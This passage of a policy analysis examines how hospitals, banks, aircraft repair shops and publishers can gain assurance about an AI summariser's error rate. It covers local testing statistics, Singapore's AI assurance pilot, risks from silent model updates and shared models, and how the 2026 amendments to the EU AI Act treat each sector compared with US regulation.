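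One recent study comes close to testing a management-system standard, ISO 9001. DNV, which competes with the Joint Commission to accredit hospitals, inspects them every year and requires them to follow ISO 9001. Kayfes (2026), in *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, compared 97 large hospitals accredited by DNV with 946 accredited by the Joint Commission. Only one of 24 outcomes, deaths from heart failure, differed significantly, and it favoured the Joint Commission. With 24 comparisons at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce 1.2 significant differences on average. Kayfes didn't adjust for differences between the hospitals, so ISO 9001 could still have a small benefit.

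Certification is probably associated with slightly fewer failures in some settings, but the association is too weak for the hospital to infer that its discharge letters will have fewer than 10 invented statements in 1,000.

### The 1% in a new place

Test results are more direct evidence than a certificate, but they may not hold outside the setting where the test was run. A well-known example is a model from Epic, which makes software for hospital records. The model warns staff about patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's patients and found it much worse at identifying sepsis than Epic had reported.

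The summariser could have the same problem. Suppose it invents a statement in 0.5% of letters when the doctor's notes are in full sentences, and in 5.5% when they are full of abbreviations. In the supplier's tests, 90% of the notes were in full sentences. At the hospital, only half are:

Supplier: 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1.0%

Hospital: 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 5.5% = 3.0%

The hospital will get 30 invented statements in 1,000 letters instead of 10. The same checks will let nine of them through to a decision instead of three.

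If the supplier published the two rates separately, the hospital could work out the 3% from its own mix of notes before buying. So a general test is much more useful when the supplier reports results by type of document. The test still can't cover a type the supplier never tested, such as notes that switch between two languages.

The meaning of "invented" can vary too. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) points out that some measures of faithfulness check whether the source supports a statement, while others check only whether the source contradicts it. Suppose a discharge letter says that the patient's mother had bowel cancer, and the notes don't mention the mother. Only the first kind of measure would count this as an error. A supplier who used the second kind could report a rate of 1% for a model that invents far more than that.

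#### How many local cases are enough

If the hospital tests 100 of its own letters and the true error rate is 1%, it has a 37% chance of finding no errors (0.99^100). If it finds none, the rate could still be as high as 3%, by the 3/n rule. If it tests 1,000 letters and finds ten errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

A test of 100 local cases can't confirm the supplier's error rate, but it can often reveal that a model is much worse than advertised. If the hospital rejects any model that makes three or more errors in 100 letters, it will reject one with a 5% error rate 88% of the time and one with a 1% rate only 8% of the time.

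Changi General Hospital in Singapore faced this problem with a language model it uses to summarise reports on colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel with a camera) and recommend when each patient should return. The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes a test by SoftServe, a consulting company, on about 100 reports that specialists had labelled. The testers concluded that this was too few to cover the variety of the hospital's documents, and suggested using 1,000.

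They also found that the recommendation was sometimes right even though the model had extracted the facts wrongly. If a patient has two separate reasons to return in three years, the model can miss one and still give the right date. The date may be wrong for the next patient, who has only the reason that the model misses. A test of the recommendations alone would have counted the first case as a success and given no warning of the second.

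### Singapore's trials

The Changi test was part of the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which Singapore launched in February 2025. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by the country's media and technology regulator, helped pair 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 firms that test it. The testers had to be independent of the organisations and examine the whole application, not only the model inside it.

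Testers used standard benchmarks for only five of the 17 applications, to check for risks such as toxic content, data leaks and poor security. To check whether an application answered correctly from an organisation's own documents, they instead used cases from the organisation or invented realistic ones.

Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Even Changi, which had historical records, needed specialists to label them. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most used a few hundred cases. At a 1% error rate, 300 summaries would contain about three invented statements, too few to determine whether abbreviations or something else causes them.

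Catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. In a guest article in the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing company Guardrails AI writes that it takes about 10,000, but that many prompts would miss such a failure about 37% of the time.

In the pilot, organisations and testers who could choose their methods mostly chose tests for the particular use. That is weaker evidence than a finding that general tests give wrong results. The organisers chose not to see the results, so they couldn't compare an application's score on a general benchmark with its error rate on local cases. The testing firms also sell tailored tests. A stronger trial would run both kinds of test on each application and check whether the application with the best general score also made the fewest errors on local cases.

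Singapore turned the pilot into a permanent programme on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by mid-2026. The later tests led to similar conclusions. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes the testing firm's work on a legal question-answering system. General-purpose test data didn't suit the law, because a newer judgment can replace an older one and a small change in the question can change the correct answer. A tester without legal knowledge could therefore mark an outdated answer as correct.

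The testers of a public health chatbot also found fixed or universal test sets inadequate for a real application, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025). *How should evaluators test AI systems, as opposed to models?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, accepts standard benchmarks as a starting point but warns that they rarely translate directly to real use. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*, from Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, describes a similar approach in a pilot that ran until March 2025, in which makers of AI medical devices worked with experts to design tests for their own products.

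The Singapore trials provide only indirect evidence for the aircraft repair shop and the publisher. The AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) includes banks and hospitals, but no business of either kind.

### What the four customers can share

The customers don't have to start from nothing. The supplier can prepare some evidence once and give it to all of them:

| Subject | What the supplier can provide to everyone | What each customer has to find out |
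|---|---|---|
| Training data | Where it came from and what it lacks | Whether its own documents are similar |
| Security | Whether instructions hidden in a document can take control of the model | What the model could then reach, such as payments or patient records |
| Changes | What the supplier changed, and when | Whether its own error rate changed |
| Known failures | Situations in which the model tends to invent things | How often those situations arise |
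| Accuracy | Error rates for several types of document | The error rate on its own cases |
| Staff | Advice on checking | How many errors its own staff catch |
| Consequences | Very little | What happens when nobody catches an error |

The shared evidence can make local tests better as well as cheaper. If the supplier warns that the model tends to fill in blank fields, the hospital can test letters for patients with no recorded allergies. The repair shop can test work cards for jobs with no stated torque (the turning force used to tighten a bolt), choosing the jobs itself because only it knows which bolts matter.

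Suppose the general evidence takes 400 hours to prepare and each local test takes 100. If each of the four customers did both, they would spend 2,000 hours in total. If they shared the general evidence, they would spend 800. Each would still need 100 hours for its own local test, which a small clinic may find hard to spare.

Customers can also rely on a common check of the testers. In May 2026, Singapore announced a programme to accredit firms that test AI.

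One lesson in AI Verify Foundation's *AI assurance reflections, insights and readiness for 2026* is that organisations can't copy and paste filters on a model's inputs and outputs from one use to another. A filter that blocks any mention of a lethal dose would be sensible in the publisher's system, but it could delete a vital warning from a discharge letter.

SR 26-2 doesn't cover generative AI, so a US bank has to decide for itself how much of this evidence to demand. It can refuse to buy without good evidence, but a small customer may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

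### When the supplier changes the model

All of this evidence describes one version of the model. Many suppliers run the model on their own computers, so they can replace it without the customer installing anything. If they don't announce the change, the hospital may keep relying on a test of a model it no longer uses.

An update can be an improvement on average and still make things worse for one customer. Suppose discharge letters make up 10% of the summaries that the supplier's customers produce:

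| | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge letters (10%) | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Everything else (90%) | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| All summaries | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The supplier can truthfully say it has cut errors by a fifth, even though the number of errors that reach a decision at the hospital has risen from 3 to 7.8 in 1,000.

The AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* describes tests of a system that lets medical students practise talking to patients. Fixing one problem sometimes caused a new one elsewhere, so the testers recommend repeating a broad range of tests after each change.

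The hospital could ask for notice of updates and the right to stay with the old version until it has tested the new one. It could also keep some old sets of notes and have the model summarise them again every month, in case the supplier forgets to give notice. A rise from about 10 errors to 26 would be fairly obvious in 1,000 sets of notes, but in 100 sets the same change would be a rise from one error to about three, which could easily be chance. The same model can also give different answers to the same question, so one new error doesn't prove that the model has changed.

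Most testers in the Singapore pilot used another language model to help check the new summaries and had people review a sample of its judgments. This saves a lot of time, but a model from the same family as the one that wrote the summaries may miss the errors that model tends to make. Leigh Bates of PwC, a consultancy that took part, mentions this risk in a guest article but says PwC hasn't seen it in its own tests so far.

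### One supplier, many customers

Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different model, and each model has a 1% chance of a bad update in any month. On average, one hospital a month will have a problem, and others can help. If all 100 use the same model, on average 99 months out of 100 will be fine, and in the other month every hospital will have the problem. The expected number of affected hospitals is the same, but a shared model could overwhelm the doctors and pharmacists who normally catch the errors.

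Checks between organisations can also fail when both use the same model. Suppose the publisher and the bank use one model to summarise a company's accounts. In the publisher's news item, the model misreads the accounts and invents a large new contract. The editor misses the error and the item is published. The model then makes the same mistake in the bank's credit memo. A careful analyst looks for confirmation, finds the news item and approves the memo. The bank appears to have two independent sources, but both errors came from the same model.

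The table of detection rates is based on the assumption that each check catches a fixed share of the errors that reach it. If the loan officer relies on that news item and catches none of the remaining errors, four in 1,000 reach a decision instead of two. Neither the bank nor the publisher could discover this by testing only its own system.

But having many customers also makes rare errors easier to find. Suppose a particular fault appears in one document in 20,000, and each of 100 customers summarises 1,000 documents a month. A single customer will see the fault about once every 20 months, and will probably dismiss it as a one-off. Together, the customers will see it about five times a month. To recognise the pattern, someone would have to collect reports from every sector, because a repair shop has no reason to tell a bank supervisor about a strange sentence in a work card.

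## Does a general law fill gaps or duplicate sector rules? The European test

The EU's AI Act covers every industry but gives the four sectors very different duties, so it isn't a good way to collect reports of the same fault from all of them. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI to report serious incidents. But medical device makers report injuries under device law instead, and the duty doesn't apply to an aircraft repair shop's software or to a news item.

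### How the Act treats each sector

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, if the product falls under a law listed in Annex I and must be assessed by a third party. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting CVs. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text of the Act with this year's changes marked.

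| Sector | Example | Provisions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A system that diagnoses eye disease | Article 6(1); Annex I, Section A | The high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside device law |
| Aircraft maintenance | A camera that finds damage | Article 2(2); Annex I, Section B; Article 108 | The Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes aviation rules |
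| Banking | A model that scores a person's credit | Article 6(2); Annex III, point 5(b) | The requirements apply, but a bank can meet some of them through its existing governance |
| Publishing | A news article written by AI | Article 50(4) | The publisher must label it, unless someone has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility |

The high-risk requirements cover how providers test and report accuracy, but they don't set an error limit. Article 9 requires a provider to test its system against measures and thresholds it has chosen in advance, which the Washington Post apparently didn't do with its podcast. Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The developer of the chest-pain classifier could still choose a flattering measure and report 95%.

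In banking, the Act fills a real gap. Point 5(b) covers the scoring of people, not companies, and it excludes fraud detection. It doesn't cover trading models either. So it mostly leaves alone the errors that cost a bank money, and covers wrongly refused applicants, who cost the bank very little. (Data protection law already gives these applicants some rights. In 2023 the EU's top court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.)

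Article 17(4) treats a bank that follows EU rules on internal governance as having met the Act's quality-management duties, except those on risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reporting. The national financial supervisor normally enforces the Act for banks, so the general law depends on a sector regulator here. But Article 43 lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess themselves, so nobody outside the bank has to examine the model before the bank uses it.

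The instruction for aviation is much weaker. Article 108 required the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account in several parts of aviation law, including airworthiness, and this year's reform added seven more articles. EASA, whose first proposal was NPA 2025-07, can therefore adapt the requirements to aircraft. This makes sense for a thermal camera, because a general authority would probably not ask whether the camera misses the same crack at every inspection.

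The publishing rule has little to do with error. Readers learn from a label that AI wrote an article, but not how often such articles are wrong. An editor who reviews an article and overlooks an invented quotation can still leave the label off. The rule applies only to text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, so it may not cover a handbook of drug doses for nurses, even though an app that calculates the same doses may count as a medical device.

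The Act's accuracy requirement might not apply to any of the four customers' versions of the summariser, even if the model invents a statement in 1% of its summaries. The hospital's version is high-risk only if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The bank might argue that its version only prepares material for a loan officer, which can exempt a listed use from the high-risk category unless the system profiles people. The repair shop has to wait for aviation rules, and the publisher can avoid labelling its text as AI-generated by having an editor review each item.

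### How machinery left and medical devices stayed

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to MedTech Europe, the Commission wanted to keep the Act's general approach but delay the high-risk requirements until the necessary standards and guidance were ready.

The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* reports that in March 2026 two parliamentary committees, wanting more certainty, voted by 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions, for fixed dates instead. On 26 March, the full Parliament went further with Amendment 44, which IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026) describes as moving the product laws in Section A of Annex I to Section B, the lighter route that aviation already used. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that members thought the Act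 could be less strict for products that sector laws already cover, such as medical devices and toys.

The Council, which represents national governments, wanted medical devices to stay under both laws. Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that disagreement over Annex I delayed them. Their compromise in May moved machinery to Section B and kept medical devices in Section A.

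Parliament approved the result on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. The Council followed on 29 June. The Official Journal text, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives 8 July as the date of the regulation and 24 July as its publication date. It came into force on 27 July. (The European Parliamentary Research Service dates the adoption to 29 May, which doesn't match the Official Journal.)

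The regulation postponed the high-risk requirements:

| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Many older systems will be exempt from these requirements for longer. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. (Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.) The exemption spares companies from reworking products that buyers already rely on, but it could also discourage improvements. A company whose eye-screening system misses 13% of cases might know how to reduce that to 8%, but put off the redesign because it would make the product subject to the whole Act.

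### Deciding what counts as duplication

Because medical devices stayed under both laws, the regulation added a way to remove overlaps. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit particular AI Act duties for products in Section A only if the sector's own law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall.

Risk management is a likely case of duplication. Device law already requires it, so there is little point in making companies do it twice. Bias is harder to classify. Suppose an eye-screening system misses 10% of cases in men and 16% in women. A device regulator might accept this because the system still finds far more disease than existing care does. The AI Act requires the provider to look for such differences and address those that could harm people or lead to discrimination. Both laws cover the system's errors, but that doesn't mean they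 give equivalent protection.

The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt these limits. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. If they all take the full time, device makers won't know which duties apply until February 2028, six months before they have to comply.

To make the overlap easier to manage, the regulation also requires the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the two laws' paperwork, risk management and quality systems. The Commission must also ask the European standards bodies for standards that help companies comply with both laws at once.

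Examiners get a common set of codes that combine sector and technology. A body that wants to assess an AI system that reads retinal photographs would apply for one code for medical devices and another for machine learning on images. This is close to a common core with sector expertise, but the codes only describe what an examiner is competent to assess and don't specify how accurate a product has to be.

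Existing device examiners that meet certain conditions can also start assessing AI before they get a separate designation under the Act, which could ease the shortage of qualified examiners. But according to the regulation's introductory text, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. It would expire about six months before device makers have to comply, so it mainly helps companies that get their products assessed early.

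### The device law may change again

The compromise on medical devices may not last. On 16 December 2025, less than a month after proposing to keep devices directly under the AI Act, the Commission proposed a revision of device law. The European Parliament (2025) describes the revision's purpose as simplifying the rules and reducing the burden on manufacturers. The revision would also move medical devices to Section B. In *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing therefore expects legislators to settle the overlap mainly through this revision.

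On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee voted on the Commission's proposal to revise the EU's medical device and in vitro diagnostic regulations (MDR and IVDR). It kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council adopted its own position on 8 December, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament will vote in December. Parliament and the Council will then have to agree on a final text.

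After the committee's vote, TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that fewer independent tests and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The warning about testing is reasonable, even though the association's members sell such tests, because without them a hospital may have only the manufacturer's own claim about a system's sensitivity. Moving the AI requirements into device law is less worrying if the same examiners still check them.

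The association also suggests less testing for manufacturers that have demonstrated high quality and safety. This could work for faults that users notice, but a clean record is weak evidence that a diagnostic system misses few patients.

### Why the standards are late

In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management.

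One explanation is that sectors are too different for general standards to work. A standard on accuracy has to suit both an eye test, whose result doctors can check, and a credit score, where the lender can't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. This may be why the first standard to appear covers how a company organises its work, which doesn't require agreement on what counts as an error.

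The other explanation is that the work was badly timed and short of people. The Commission requested the standards more than a year before the Act came into force, so the committees started writing them for a law that legislators were still changing. Once the law was in force, the committees had about nine months until the first deadline.

Several facts support this second explanation. The quality-management standard was more than a year late, although it does not cover the questions on which sectors disagree most. EU countries were also late in setting up the authorities that enforce the Act, and differences between banks and hospitals can hardly explain that delay. Work within single sectors has also been slow, as with the aviation standard ED-324 and the FDA's guidance on AI devices.

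The delay is therefore weak evidence that general standards can't work. It also doesn't prove that the committees lacked staff or money, because AI may be a hard subject to write standards for. The contents of the remaining standards will be a better test. If the accuracy standard explains how to measure errors but lets each provider choose its own threshold, that would suggest that sectors can share methods of measuring error but not limits on how much is acceptable.

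Further delays to the standards would burden companies more now that the dates are fixed. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do so only if it also follows harmonised standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, that cover all the AI requirements. Until those exist, it needs an outside assessment. Late standards may therefore give buyers more independent evidence, though probably not where it is most useful.

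### Criticism of the compromise

Trade unions objected to the decision on machinery because it could leave workers unprotected until new rules arrive, as in Ståhl and Romani's forklift example. The regulation partly addresses this concern. The new machinery rules must give a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the AI Act's own requirements for products. The final text omits Parliament's earlier wording, which would have prevented the new rules from going beyond the AI Act.

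This answer is stronger for manufacturers' duties than for employers' duties. The regulation requires the Commission to carry over the Act's requirements on, for example, data, accuracy, human oversight and incident reporting. It doesn't mention Article 26, which requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work. A warehouse could introduce the forklift's AI system without telling them first, unless national law or another EU rule requires it. DIGITALEUROPE therefore overstates the case when it says that all high-risk obligations remain under Section B.

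In April, MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* made a similar case for medical devices, arguing that Parliament's version kept the safeguards and only moved the checking to examiners who already knew the products. That describes the aim fairly, but Section B doesn't guarantee the result, because the strength of the safeguards depends on what legislators write into each sector's law. For aviation, the Commission has to take the AI requirements "into account". For machinery, it has to ensure that they "are reflected", which leaves it less freedom to drop one. If devices move to Section B, the choice between these wordings could matter more than the move itself.

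Credit scoring also supports the broader criticism of fixed risk categories made in the study by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and colleagues. A model used to assess a €200 instalment plan for a sofa is in the same category as one used for mortgages. But a model used to assess a loan application from a baker's company falls outside point 5(b), even if a refusal would close the bakery.

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow clerical task. Systems that profile people can't use the exemption, so it won't help the sofa shop. But the fixed category mainly determines how much work the provider has to do. The provider can still choose a looser error threshold for small purchases than for mortgages, since the Act asks for thresholds suited to the system's purpose.

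### The American alternative

The United States relies on sector agencies instead of a general AI law:

| Use | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing eye disease | Device law, plus the AI Act from August 2028 | FDA review |
| Lending to individuals | The AI Act from December 2027, enforced by financial supervisors | Bank supervisors' guidance and fair-lending law |
| Inspecting aircraft | EASA rules that take the AI Act into account | FAA rules |
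| Publishing news | A label, unless someone reviews the text and takes responsibility | No general federal labelling duty |
| Sorting CVs | The AI Act from December 2027 | Discrimination law and some local rules |

The American approach has worked best where a strong agency already existed. The FDA didn't need an AI law to judge IDx-DR against numerical goals. The European Act wouldn't have supplied those goals, so a device regulator, or somebody else who knows the disease, would still have had to choose them.

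Sector agencies also leave gaps. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, and the FDA doesn't review some software that recommends treatments to doctors. Each agency decides how far its rules extend, and nobody has to check for uses that no agency covers. The EU at least has a list that legislators can compare with what companies are doing.

The difference is clearest in hiring. American discrimination law applies whether a person or a program rejects an applicant, but no federal agency approves CV-sorting software before employers use it. In 2023, New York City began requiring employers to have such software audited for bias. The audits compare how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, so a program that wrongly rejected half the qualified applicants in every group could still get a perfect result.

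From December 2027, European employers should receive an accuracy figure with hiring software. A rejected applicant will be able to ask what part the software played in the decision, but the instructions that contain the figure go to the employer.
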